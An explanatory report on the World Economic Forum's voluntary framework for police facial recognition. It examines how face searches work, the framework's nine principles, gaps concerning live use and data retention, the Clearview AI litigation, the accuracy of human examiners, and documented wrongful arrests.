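# The World Economic Forum's Proposed Limits on Police Facial Recognition, Compared with Binding Law and Calls for Bans

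## What did the World Economic Forum propose?

Facial recognition software compares a face in one image with faces in others and reports how alike they are. Police use it to try to identify people in photographs or video. In October 2021 the World Economic Forum, the Geneva foundation best known for its annual meeting in Davos, published draft limits on police use of the software. Its partners were INTERPOL, through which police in 195 countries cooperate; UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice; and the national police of the Netherlands. In November 2022 the four bodies issued a revised version, *A Policy Framework for Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (2022), or "the Framework". The Framework, which no police force has to follow, consists of nine principles and a questionnaire that a force can use to assess itself.

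### How a face search works

One of the publishers' examples is cash-machine fraud. A camera in the machine films a thief withdrawing money from another person's account. An investigator picks a usable still from the footage as the probe image. The police want to know whether the thief is in their reference database, which typically holds mugshots of suspects and convicted people.

The software converts the face in each photograph into a set of numbers, then compares the two sets. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, describes three components. A detector finds the face and crops it to a small square, sometimes only 112 pixels a side. A neural network converts the square into numbers, called a biometric template. A comparator then takes two templates and produces a similarity score, often on a scale from 0 to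 1. A high score suggests that both images show the same person but doesn't prove it, because no two photographs of a face are identical. Lighting, expression, head position and camera noise all vary, and the network has to ignore those differences while still picking up the ones that separate one person from another.

A search repeats this comparison for every template in the database, ranks the scores and returns the faces with the highest scores as a candidate list. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) labels the operator's two settings R and T. R is the maximum number of candidates on the list, and T is the threshold score a face must exceed to be included. When T is zero, the search always returns R faces, even if the person in the probe image is not in the database. If the cash-machine thief has never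 had a mugshot taken, the top candidate is then the stranger on file who looks most like the thief.

Raising the threshold removes some of these false positives, or reports of a match where there is none. Raising it too far causes false negatives, where the software fails to report a person who is in the database. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, measured both errors in software from the company Idemia, using a reference database of about 180,000 images. With the threshold at 2010 on the software's own scale, 5 percent of searches for people who were not in the database returned a match. At 7727, 5 percent of searches for people who were in the database failed to find them. At thresholds between 3052 and 3981, the software made neither error.

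That error-free band depends on the quality of the photographs. The test subjects were mostly volunteers and actors, with their faces in focus and about 200 pixels between the eyes. Stills from a cash machine are often much worse, and the laboratory warns that police may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. The National Academies report that, with standardised photographs of cooperative subjects, the leading software of 2023 found the correct entry in 99.9 percent of searches of a database of 12 million mugshots. Without those conditions, they write, accuracy "falls off sharply".

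Even a good search gives the police a list of faces and scores that someone must interpret. Under the international standard *Information technology — Vocabulary* (ISO/IEC, 2021), returning a candidate list does not count as an identification decision. The Netherlands Police pass the list to facial examiners, specialists who compare two face images feature by feature. If the examiners find a possible match, detectives receive it as a lead for further investigation, which is not itself proof of identity.

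### Verification, identification and live use

The same software can perform verification or identification. One-to-one verification compares a face with a single reference image to answer the question, in the National Academies' words, "is this person who they say they are?" One-to-many identification compares a face with a whole database to find out who the person is, as in the cash-machine search. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives unlocking a phone as an example of verification and associates identification with investigations. A verification error affects someone who has turned up and claimed an identity, while an identification error can affect anyone in the database, including people who were nowhere near the crime. A larger database increases the chance of an accidental resemblance.

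The Framework's glossary appears to swap the definitions of "biometric identification" and "biometric verification". It defines the first as applications that verify a claim of identity, and the second as applications that search a database for a person. ISO/IEC and the European Union's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, define the terms the other way round. This looks like an editing slip, because the Framework's main text uses both terms correctly, as do separate glossary entries for "face identification" and "face verification". A police force that copied the two faulty entries into its own policy would be calling a search of its mugshot database "verification".

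Facial recognition searches also differ in timing. In a post-event search, also called retrospective facial recognition, the police start from an image recorded earlier. In live facial recognition, which the Framework and EU law call "real-time", a camera films people as they pass, and the software immediately compares each face with a watchlist of faces the police are looking for. The cash-machine search compares one unknown face with those of people already on file, whereas a live deployment checks every passer-by against the watchlist and so processes the faces of a great many people whom nobody suspects of anything.

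Some uses fall between the two, as when an officer photographs a person in the street and searches a database on the spot. The Framework classes this as a form of real-time use, while the National Physical Laboratory treats it as a separate, near-real-time category called "operator initiated" facial recognition.

### What the Framework contains

From 2019 to 2020, the World Economic Forum developed rules for facial recognition systems that replace tickets at places such as railway platforms and airports. It turned to police investigations in November 2020, and the draft came out on 5 October 2021. The Forum's announcement, *Law Enforcement Agencies Develop Best Practices for Using Facial Recognition* (2021), described the draft as the most comprehensive policy response to the technology's risks. Six police agencies then tried the draft, and the publishers released the revision on 3 November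 2022.

Two of the four publishers, INTERPOL and the Netherlands Police, run face searches themselves. In UNICRI's announcement of the revised version, *Proposed Law Enforcement Principles on the Responsible Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2022), an INTERPOL director credited the organisation's system with identifying more than 2,000 people since 2016 but gave no figure for wrong leads. The publishers say they aim to balance the needs of the police with the concerns of critics. They assume that police may use the technology if they use it well, but they ask each force to document why it chose facial recognition over the alternatives.

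The nine principles, each with a rough indication of its subject, are:

1. *Respect for human and fundamental rights*: police search faces only within a lawful investigation, under effective oversight.
2. *Necessary and proportional use*: a search serves a single specific goal.
3. *Human oversight and accountability*: experts examine what the software returns, and somebody answers for the outcome.
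4. *Optimization of system performance*: police choose software on the strength of independent tests.
5. *Mitigation of error and bias*: vendors and police look for both, before deployment and after it.
6. *Legitimacy of probe images and reference databases*: police need a legal basis for the pictures on both sides of the comparison.
7. *Integrity of images and metadata*: photographs meet quality standards, and police can trace where they came from.
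8. *Skilled human interface and decision-making*: this one deals with training and recruitment.
9. *Transparency*: the public can find out how the police use the system.

The publishers call the first principle the overarching one and list the other eight in no particular order. Most headings have between five and ten numbered provisions. Error and bias has only one and transparency has three, but both include long lists of sub-items. Nearly all the provisions use the word "should", even the prohibitions. For example, sending images to a public cloud service outside the jurisdiction "should be prohibited". The questionnaire has questions under the same nine headings so that a police force can check its own rules and practice against the principles.

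### What falls outside it

The Framework applies to law enforcement investigations. It excludes police work connected with issuing or checking passports, residence permits and identity cards, though such work may use the same software.

The publishers also wrote the principles mainly for post-event searches. They describe the guidance as "equally applicable" to live use, but also say that a force which wants to use facial recognition live will need "additional safeguards and higher standards". A few provisions address live use, chiefly who should authorise it and what should happen to the results and the images. The publishers leave the other extra safeguards largely unspecified, and they concede in their conclusion that the subject needs further consideration. For example, the principles do not specify how many faces a watchlist may hold or how accurate the software must be before police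 use it on a crowd.

In 2022 the publishers could defend this emphasis by pointing out that only a few agencies had taken live facial recognition beyond trials, but its use has since spread. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reported 173 arrests from a six-month pilot of fixed live cameras in Croydon, south London, and an £11 million investment to triple the number of live facial recognition vans in England and Wales. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026) described Italy's deployment as part of a flurry of activity in Europe. The Framework therefore covers least thoroughly a use that has been spreading since its publication and that its own publishers consider the most sensitive.

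### Three kinds of response

The Framework proposes voluntary limits on police facial recognition. The other two broad kinds of response are binding law and bans or moratoria. The three differ in whom they bind, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

The Framework's limits are voluntary, so they bind only the police forces that adopt them. Each force checks its own compliance by filling in a questionnaire. The publishers recommend that forces make the results public and encourage outside audits, but they cannot require either. A force that falls short may face criticism, but the Framework imposes no penalty. The publishers also ask national policy-makers to use the text as a guide when they write or amend legislation, and any principle that a parliament enacted would bind the police in that country.

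Binding law applies to the police whether or not they agree with it. A regulator or a court can usually check what they do, and a breach can have legal consequences. For example, under plans the Home Office announced on 4 November 2026, all forces would have to follow a legal code of practice. An independent watchdog would oversee them and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using facial recognition.

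A ban forbids the use outright, while a moratorium suspends it until a stated condition is met, usually a new law. San Francisco, Oakland and Boston have banned facial recognition by their public agencies, as *This is best practice for using facial recognition in law enforcement* (Madzou, Riemen and colleagues) noted when introducing the 2021 draft. A bill that US lawmakers revived in September 2026 works more like a moratorium. It would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems, according to *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026). A ban or moratorium adopted by a legislature is also binding law, and its enforcement depends on what the legislature wrote. An inspector enforcing a ban only has to show that the police searched, while one enforcing a law that regulates searches must find out whether they searched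 properly.

Whether someone asks for a ban or a moratorium depends a good deal on what they object to. In 2021 the UN human rights office repeated calls for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, at least until authorities could show that the systems had no significant problems of accuracy or discrimination and met robust privacy standards. Better software and data protection could in principle meet those conditions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, considers face recognition too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not" (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*), so no test result would answer its objection.

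## When may police run a search, and against which photographs?

Unlike the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Framework accepts a face search if the police have a good enough reason for it and hold the photographs lawfully. Principles 1 and 2 deal mainly with the reason, and Principle 6 with the photographs.

One scenario in the World Economic Forum's text is a good test of both questions. Thieves have broken into a museum and stolen art. Investigators suspect a man who has stolen in a similar way before, and they want to know whether he was in the museum on the day of the theft or in the days before it. They put the face of every visitor and staff member in the security footage into a database used only for this investigation, then search it with a photograph of the suspect from an earlier case. If two examiners agree on a possible match, the investigators receive it as a lead.

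The museum search reverses the cash-machine search. It starts with a known face and compares it with images of people who are on file only because they visited a museum or work there. Madzou and colleagues introduced the 2021 draft by describing reference databases as holding images of criminals and missing persons, which doesn't fit this case. The 2022 glossary includes a second type, the "investigative special database". The publishers offer their scenarios only as illustrations, without reference to any law or principle that might limit them, so they do not claim that the museum search would satisfy their own rules.

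### A good enough reason

Under Principle 1.1, police should search faces only within a lawful investigation, and only to help identify criminals and fugitives, missing persons, victims or "persons of interest". The museum search meets this condition because a public prosecutor has opened a criminal investigation and the suspect is at least a person of interest. But the publishers don't define that term or set a minimum level of suspicion. The case against this man consists of police intelligence and a familiar method, and whether that is enough depends on national law. Police don't need to suspect the visitors of anything, because the condition applies only to the person they are looking for.

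Principle 1.2 commits police to the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights (the Universal Declaration and the two UN covenants of 1966) and other treaties. These rights include privacy, non-discrimination and peaceful assembly. Many allow restrictions, and Principle 1.3 sets the conditions. The law must provide for the restriction, and police must not apply it arbitrarily. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate policing aim, and should be the least intrusive way to pursue that aim.

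In the museum case, the obvious less intrusive method is for an officer to watch the footage. The police already know what the suspect looks like, so they could look for him without turning any visitor's face into a template. This is feasible for one entrance camera and one day, but much less so for thirty cameras and two weeks. If 2,000 people visit each day and the police take five days of footage, facial recognition would process up to 10,000 faces to check a suspicion about one man. The Framework contains no scale for judging whether that is proportionate to the theft of the art. A legislature could set one, for example by allowing such databases only for offences that carry a certain minimum sentence.

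Under Principle 2.2, police should document why they chose facial recognition over the alternatives. It isn't clear how often they must do this. The wording could cover each search, but the matching questionnaire item concerns the alternatives a force considered before deciding to deploy the technology. On that reading, a force writes the justification once, when it adopts the software. A general reason, such as saving detectives' time, would then cover every later case, and nobody would have to explain why an officer could not have watched the museum's footage instead. The publishers also don't say who should receive the document.

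Principle 2.1 is even vaguer. The decision to use the technology should strike a "fair balance" between letting police deploy the latest technologies and protecting human rights. The 2021 draft, which AI Business' *WEF and INTERPOL draw up best practices for using facial recognition* quotes in part, already contained that sentence. The article also quotes a sentence from the draft that is missing from the 2022 principles: facial recognition "should never be used without cause and need". The requirements of a lawful investigation and of necessity impose most of the same limits, so the revision probably did not loosen the rule. But a supervisor can apply a flat ban on use without cause more easily than a "fair balance" test.

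### Which crimes, and how many goals?

Under Principle 2.4, laws or policies should specify the classes of crime or investigation for which police may use facial recognition. The publishers do not name any. Their scenarios range from cash-machine fraud to child abuse and terrorism, so they evidently do not want to reserve the technology for the most serious offences. A country would comply whether it listed only murder and kidnapping or every offence in its criminal code. With the shorter list, the museum search would be acceptable only if the country added theft.

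A police force in a country with no such list cannot fix the problem itself, because the principle calls for action by governments and legislatures. The questionnaire lets a force record that it is non-compliant and can take no action, provided it explains why. Principle 2.4 also accepts a policy in place of a law, although under Principle 1.3 restrictions on rights "must be established in law". A list of crimes in a ministry circular would therefore satisfy 2.4 but might fail 1.3.

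Principle 2.3 limits each use of the technology, from the request to what police do with the result, to "a single specific goal". Once the museum database exists, detectives might want to compare all 10,000 faces with the national mugshot collection to look for other known thieves, or to search for people wanted over unpaid fines. Pursuing fines is plainly a different goal. The search for known thieves is harder to classify. It falls outside the goal "establish whether this man was in the museum" but within "find out who stole the art". The principle therefore restrains police only as much as the wording of their request does, and the publishers set no standard for how narrow that wording must be. They also do not say whether police could open a second search of the same database with a new goal.

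Principle 2.5 comes closest to a rule about bystanders. In its statement on the 2021 draft, the World Economic Forum listed preventing untargeted surveillance among the subjects that policy-makers had largely overlooked. Under 2.5, police should collect images from publicly accessible places for identification only in a fixed list of use cases, within a limited area and for an established processing period. The list is again a matter for national law or policy. In a museum, which is presumably a publicly accessible place, the area is the building. The period is harder to state, because the phrase could mean the days of footage police take or how long they keep processing it. Both affect visitors, and a careful national rule would limit both.

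### Live use and the 24-hour rule

In the museum case, police have time to prepare because the footage already exists. In the publishers' scenario for live use, police are searching for a terrorist on the run after an attack. They take his picture from camera footage and compare it with the faces passing other cameras in the area where they think he is. If they get a possible match, they send a patrol to look for him. According to the publishers, neither INTERPOL nor the Netherlands Police had done this.

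Under Principle 2.6, an independent authority responsible for overseeing police operations, such as an ethics committee, should also authorise live use in advance. If there isn't enough time, the police may authorise it through their own chain of command, but they should then inform the authority as soon as possible, and no later than 24 hours after doing so. They have to justify the live use and explain why they could not wait.

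The rule requires notice within 24 hours, which is weaker than approval. It includes no procedure for cases where the authority disagrees, whereas EU law requires police to stop and delete the data if the authority refuses. The operation may already be over when the authority learns of it. An overseer who keeps receiving late notices could at least ask why the force so often needs to act urgently.

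Live use may also proceed without expert review. Ordinarily, an examiner must interpret the software's results before the force issues any conclusion. Principle 3.1 makes one exception, "described in Principle 2.6", but Principle 2.6 does not describe it. The explanation, in a separate box, is that police may exceptionally have to act too fast to wait for an examiner, for example during a terrorist attack or when there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety.

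The box therefore concerns grave threats, while principle 2.6 depends only on whether there is time to ask for permission. A force that copied the numbered principles into its rulebook but left out the box could skip the examiner in a hurried operation against pickpockets. The publishers almost certainly did not intend this, and they could have prevented it by putting the threat test into 2.6.

Under the principle, officers should use a live result only to verify a person's identity and make further checks. On a plain reading, they may stop the person and ask who they are, but may not arrest them on the match alone. The police should also delete all images from the operation, both pictures and templates, in line with their policies on storing live images. The principle sets no deadline for deletion.

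On-the-spot searches by officers in the street also count as real-time use, which causes a practical difficulty. Taken literally, 2.6 would require officers to get independent authorisation before every such check or notify the authority afterwards. Perhaps the authority could give standing permission for a class of checks, but the publishers don't address this. In their border-control scenario, a guard sends a traveller's photograph to INTERPOL for an urgent search in what they call near real time. They insist that experts still review the result, but don't mention authorisation under 2.6.

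### Reading more than identity from a face

Under Principle 2.7, police should use facial recognition and "other face analysis technologies" only to identify people, recognise them or verify who they are. They should not use these tools to infer a person's ethnicity, gender, sex, age, emotion, opinion, health, religion or sexual orientation from a photograph, or for predictive analysis. The publishers don't define predictive analysis, but it presumably covers attempts to forecast who will commit a crime.

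This is the firmest rule in Principle 2. It has no exception for emergencies and applies regardless of what national law permits. Under it, the police in the museum may look for their suspect, but they may not use the software to pick out visitors who seem nervous or narrow the search by guessing at ethnicity.

The ban on inferring age may conflict with one of the publishers' own scenarios. They write that in child abuse cases, facial recognition can show whether the same child appears in several images and help estimate how long the abuse lasted. Estimating this from the dates of the files would not break the ban, but having the software judge the child's age from the face would, since the publishers make no exception for victims.

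The ban also concerns what the software guesses, but police can learn the same things by other means. A force that identified everyone at a political demonstration would know a good deal about their opinions without analysing their expressions. The right to peaceful assembly in Principle 1.2 and the requirement for a lawful investigation with a specific goal protect against that. In the publishers' riot scenario, police search only for the one person whom a camera recorded attacking officers.

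### Photographs the police may use

Principle 6 requires a legal basis for collecting or keeping photographs, such as a statute that lets police photograph people they arrest. Police should collect probe images for a specific purpose (6.2) and use reference databases only with authorisation from the competent authorities (6.3). They should handle both in line with the applicable rules on storage, retention, deletion and purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose should not be used for another (6.1).

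The publishers explain that, in the scenario, a public prosecutor would authorise the seizure of the footage. This supplies both the legal basis and the authority, provided national law gives prosecutors that power. The publishers add that police can also fill a special database with pictures from social media and electronic devices. Police would need a legal basis for those pictures as well.

The suspect's photograph is more troublesome because police collected it for an earlier investigation. If it is a mugshot that they may lawfully keep and search with, there is no difficulty. But if it was a probe image in a case that is now closed, Principle 6.8 lets police keep it "for accountability purposes", which hardly covers investigating a new theft. National retention rules have to determine whether police may use it, and what happens if a court acquitted the man in the earlier case.

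Under Principle 6.4, police should not add probe images to a reference database by default, so that it does not grow with every search. They may store an image of someone they have not identified, but should label it by category, such as unidentified suspect or unidentified victim, and record why they added it. Examiners should be able to search each category separately, with the necessary authorisation. If an unidentified suspect turns out to be a bystander, police should remove the image.

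Police have a sound reason to keep such pictures, because a man they cannot name today may be arrested next year, and his mugshot would then match the old still. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy*, from an American state office that searches faces for other police agencies, likewise distinguishes a repository of known people from "unsolved image files" of unknown suspects. The trial of the 2021 draft seems to have made the problem clearer. McCarthy (2022) of UNICRI reported as one lesson, in project slides titled *Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition*, that storing unidentified probe images can be complex and needs specific policies.

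Principle 6.5 would prohibit police from exporting the images to a facial recognition system in a public cloud that might lie outside the local jurisdiction. A public cloud is computing capacity that a provider rents to many customers. Images of the museum's visitors should therefore not be sent to a shared server in another country, where local courts might be unable to protect those visitors. The provision does not cover a public cloud inside the country, or a transfer to another police body's own system, such as the transfer to INTERPOL in the border-control scenario.

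### Clearview AI as a test case

Under Principle 6.3, police should not use reference databases that include data "collected without legal basis from the internet". The best-known database that might fall under this rule belongs to Clearview AI, an American company. *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, a case note from the London barristers' chambers 11KBW, describes how Clearview scrapes images of faces from the public internet, converts them into numbers and stores them in a database that its clients can search. The database held more than 3 billion images by early 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). Principle 6.3 does not name Clearview, but the Framework's introduction lists the controversy over the company among the events of 2020 that increased distrust of the police.

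Read literally, 6.3 bars police from using a database that includes any unlawfully collected data, even if all its other pictures were collected lawfully. Clearview's database has billions of photographs of people in many countries, so it could hardly pass unless scraping were lawful nearly everywhere. But the publishers do not specify which country's law applies. It could be the country where the police work, where the company is based or where the person in the photograph lives.

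A British case against Clearview was still undecided more than three years after it began. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, fined the company £7.5 million for scraping images of UK residents and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the company fell outside the data protection rules because it worked only for foreign governments, according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*. In October 2025 a higher tribunal held that the regulator did have jurisdiction and left the lower tribunal to decide the substance of the appeal, as A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal* explains.

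Clearview took the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, which listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. The judges must consider whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK. If it doesn't, they must consider whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the regulation. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, took this outline of the issues from Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator in the case. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview denies that its technology monitors behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business.

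Neither outcome would directly answer the question in Principle 6.3. If Clearview wins, British data protection law does not cover the company's processing, but that would not establish that it had a legal basis for collecting the pictures. If it loses, the lower tribunal still has to rule on the substance. A police force that wanted a final judgment before applying 6.3 to these photographs could have waited more than four years without getting one. The cautious course is to avoid a database that the regulator considers unlawful.

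An American agency that regards scraping public websites as lawful at home, however, could claim to comply with Principle 6.3, and nothing in the principle would show that it was wrong. In July 2026, Cushing and Masnick's *Clearview stories* described US Immigration and Customs Enforcement as a paying customer of Clearview. Principle 6.5 gives police outside the United States a further reason for caution, because to search Clearview's database they must submit a probe image to an American company's online service, which may well mean exporting it from their own jurisdiction. That objection would apply even if every photograph in the database were lawful.

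### What happens to the visitors' faces?

After the museum case ends, the police still hold thousands of face images of people who had nothing to do with it. Principle 6.6 requires a strict chain of custody for these images, with clear rules on who may see them. Principle 6.7 requires a protocol for when to delete them and how to dispose of them. Disposal should protect the privacy of the people shown. The principles set no maximum retention period, so the force and national law determine how long police may keep the images.

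Under Principle 6.8, once police have solved a case or concluded the investigation, they should delete the biometric template of the probe image and store the original photograph for accountability, as far as national law allows. The template makes a face searchable, while the photograph is a record of what the police did. McCarthy lists this distinction among the lessons of the trial because the two may need different treatment. But anyone with the photograph and the software can make a new template, so deletion works only if the access rules in Principle 6.6 prevent this.

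But in the museum case, the probe image shows the suspect, and the visitors' faces make up the reference database. The only explicit rule on deleting templates after a recorded search, 6.8, therefore covers the suspect's template but not the visitors'. The questionnaire also has an item on deleting the probe image's template but none on deleting templates from a special database.

Elsewhere, the publishers give two different accounts of what happens to a special database after its use, and do not say which they mean. In the main text, the police remove it from the operational system when the investigation ends, and store it for accountability and in case a court needs it. The glossary defines a special database as one "which is deleted when the case is closed". Both could be true if the investigation ends before the case closes, because the police could keep the database through the trial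 and delete it afterwards. But nothing would then remain for anyone who wanted to check the search later.

One good reason to keep the database for a while is that the defence may need it. If the software matched the suspect to a blurred figure by the entrance, his lawyer may want to see which other visitors it ranked almost as high, and can't do so once the police have deleted the database. A visitor, however, would want the police to erase a record of where he was on a particular afternoon. A national law could serve both by sealing the database until the last appeal and then requiring its destruction. The Framework leaves that choice open, so a museum visitor has a weaker assurance than someone who walks past a live police camera, whose picture and template the police are expressly instructed to delete under Principle 2.6.

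## Can human reviewers catch a wrong match?

After police run a lawful search, the World Economic Forum and its partners would have trained reviewers decide whether any face on the candidate list belongs to the person in the probe image. The reviewers would check one another's work, and police would treat even their joint answer as only an investigative lead. The Forum and its partners conclude that the risk of wrongful arrests "can be minimized if this approach is strictly implemented". Whether that is true depends on how accurately trained reviewers compare strangers' faces and on what detectives do once they have a name.

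### The rules for reviewers

Under Principle 3.1, a force should never issue conclusions from a search until an examiner, overseen by a manager with the right expertise, has interpreted the results. Principle 3.2 reserves the software for trained users. Both allow the exception for urgent live use. Under Principle 3.3, a second expert should check each result before it goes to the investigators. If the experts can't agree, the conclusion that finds the least similarity between the faces prevails.

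Principle 3.3 allows either "blind verification" or "examination by a second expert". Blind verification is the stronger check, because a second expert who knows a colleague has already found a match has a reason to find one too. But a force could satisfy the principle by having a second expert read the first examiner's conclusion and agree with it.

Under Principle 8, reviewers' training should cover how to set the threshold and the length of the candidate list, and how the software's accuracy varies between demographic groups. It should also cover twins, siblings and manipulated images, and human weaknesses such as trusting the machine too much, overrating one's own ability and finding it harder to tell apart faces of another race. Because people differ in their natural ability to recognise faces, under Principle 8.5, forces should take scores on face comparison tests into account when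 they recruit examiners.

The publishers set no minimum hours of training and no pass mark for the tests. They report that training varied greatly in nature, scope and duration among the agencies in the 2022 trial, so two forces could both claim to follow Principle 8 and have very differently prepared examiners.

### The Dutch procedure

The publishers describe how the Netherlands Police handle a search, in four steps:

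1. *Request.* An investigation team, supervised by a public prosecutor, gathers images of the suspect. The team can ask officers or witnesses whether they recognise the person, or it can request a face search.
2. *Search.* A facial examiner who works separately from the investigation team judges whether the probe image is good enough. If it is, the examiner adjusts the software's settings and runs the search, and may mark points such as the centre of the eye sockets to help the software.
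3. *Comparison.* The examiner compares the probe image with the candidates by eye, without knowing the background to the case. The answer is either "possible match" or "no recognition", with a note of the similarities and differences.
4. *Review.* After a possible match, two more experts each compare the two images independently. After "no recognition", another expert repeats the whole search in case the first examiner missed someone. If the repeat search produces a possible match, two further experts review it.

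The investigators then receive the result and try to corroborate it or rule it out.

The publishers' text and diagram give different rules for step 4. According to the text, the reviewers report a consensus or, failing that, the most conservative conclusion. According to the diagram, they report a positive result only if all three experts, including the first examiner, reach the same conclusion. If two of the three see many similarities and the third sees only some, the investigators would presumably still receive a possible match under the text's rule, with the weaker description attached, but under the diagram's rule they would receive nothing. Both rules block the match when one reviewer thinks the faces belong to different people. They differ in borderline cases, where reviewers are most likely to accept a lookalike.

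Other forces need not go this far. INTERPOL uses only one reviewer after the first examiner, according to an endnote, and the publishers' cash-machine and museum scenarios also include only one. In the Dutch and INTERPOL model, examiners work apart from the investigators and know nothing of the prosecution, but some agencies in the trial organised the work differently.

### How well do people compare faces?

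Most people are bad at matching the faces of strangers. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, a study of Italy's automatic image recognition system, cites an earlier experiment in which participants were wrong more than 50 percent of the time with adult faces and more than 60 percent with children's.

Professionals make many errors too. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites studies in which professional facial examiners had average error rates of around 30 percent on simulated searches, with large differences between individuals. The images were better than the ones police often work with, in which faces are blurred or partly hidden. Errors include missing the right person, so the 30 percent figure isn't the rate at which examiners accuse innocent people.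 Professionals tend to be more cautious than novices, which should shift some of their errors from false accusations to missed suspects.

It is less clear that training makes people better. Stewart and Kukucka describe its benefits as small and inconsistent, and point out that experience helps only when people find out whether their earlier decisions were right. A police examiner may never find out, because a case can collapse for many reasons and a detective who drops a lead may not report back. If examiners don't get that feedback, Principle 8.5 on recruitment may improve accuracy more than the long training syllabus in 8.4.

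Some police forces already look for "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, invited the whole Berlin police force, about 18,000 officers, to volunteer. They analysed the results of the 270 who completed three laboratory tests and five tests built from authentic police material. Sixty-eight qualified as super-recognisers on the laboratory tests. As a group, they did better than the others on all five police tests, by between 0.4 and 1.3 standard deviations.

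The laboratory tests were less useful for judging individuals, however, and their limited sensitivity means a force relying on them alone could overlook capable officers. Ramon and Vowels therefore recommend tests that resemble the work. The Framework's questionnaire asks only whether a force mainly hires people who do well on "standardized face comparison tests", and a force could answer yes even if its test is a poor predictor of how well people compare faces in grainy footage.

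There is less evidence on people and software working together. According to Ramon and Vowels, earlier studies suggest that help from software can improve an average person's performance but can also harm or bias it. They add that nobody has investigated whether super-recognisers improve on the software's results with authentic forensic material. This gap matters because the Framework relies on skilled people to correct the software's mistakes on images of this kind.

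Additional reviewers should help, but it is hard to say how much. Suppose, as an illustration, that the 30 percent figure above is each expert's chance of wrongly accepting a particular lookalike. If their mistakes were unrelated, both of INTERPOL's experts would accept him in 9 percent of cases, and all three Dutch experts in 2.7 percent. The real figures would probably be higher, because the experts examine the same two photographs, and a resemblance that fools one may well fool the others.

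### Does the software sway the person checking it?

Stewart and Kukucka tested this with 149 American adults recruited online. In each of two simulated searches, participants compared a surveillance image of a criminal with three candidates. All the candidates were presumably innocent people the researchers had found through reverse image searches, so the right answer was always "none of them".

In one search, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 as the most similar to the criminal, at an average of 4.21 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.58 for a score of 90 and 3.20 for a score of 84. But the scores didn't affect participants' final choices, and each score received about a third of the picks. In all, 74 percent of participants picked an innocent man.

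In the other search, the researchers randomly assigned descriptions to the candidates. One had committed similar crimes, one was already in prison when the crime took place and one was a former member of the Coast Guard. This time 57 percent of participants picked someone. Of these 84 people, 51 percent chose the man with the criminal record, 23 percent chose the Coast Guard veteran and 26 percent chose the man in prison, even though he had an alibi. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" but not the dates.

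These participants were not examiners, and many weren't paying close attention. Of the 149, 128 made at least two mistakes on a six-item attention check. Their high error rates are therefore weak evidence of how professionals would perform. The evidence of bias is stronger, because the researchers assigned the scores and descriptions at random, and inattention would normally weaken such effects. The experiment can't show whether a criminal record sways people more than a score does, since all the faces in one search were white and all those in the other were Black.

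Fingerprint work provides better evidence about professionals. In an earlier experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, researchers shuffled the candidate lists from a fingerprint system before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people comparing two faces rely more on the software when they are short of time. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* suggests that super-recognisers, like other experts, may let expectations guide their judgment despite their exceptional ability.

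The Dutch procedure guards against part of this problem. Its examiners don't know the background to the case, so a suspect's reputation shouldn't influence them. But the publishers don't ask forces to hide the software's scores or shuffle the candidates, both of which Stewart and Kukucka recommend.

The blind review in step 4 is also flawed because reviewers who know the procedure can guess what the first examiner concluded. The two reviewers receive a pair of images only after a colleague has found a possible match, since a finding of "no recognition" leads to a new search instead. A force could fix this by mixing in pairs that it knows show different people. Similarly, Stewart and Kukucka propose adding faces to candidate lists of people who could not have committed the crime, such as someone who had already died. If an examiner picked one of them, this would reveal an error that might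 otherwise never be discovered.

### Known wrongful arrests

Most documented wrongful arrests after face searches come from the United States. In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of at least seven. By spring 2026 its lawyers Yu and Wessler had counted 14, the earliest from February 2019 and the latest from August 2025.

At least three other reported cases are not on their list, which brings the total to at least 17. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, includes Jason Vernau among the people wrongly arrested. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* mentions a North Carolina man whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested. He spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges. The third is Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024.

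The true number could be much higher. In 2024 the Washington Post found that police had arrested hundreds of Americans after facial recognition connected them to a crime, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database. Police seldom disclose these searches, so many of the people arrested never knew about them and couldn't report them as the cause. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches led to arrests and how many of those arrests were sound.

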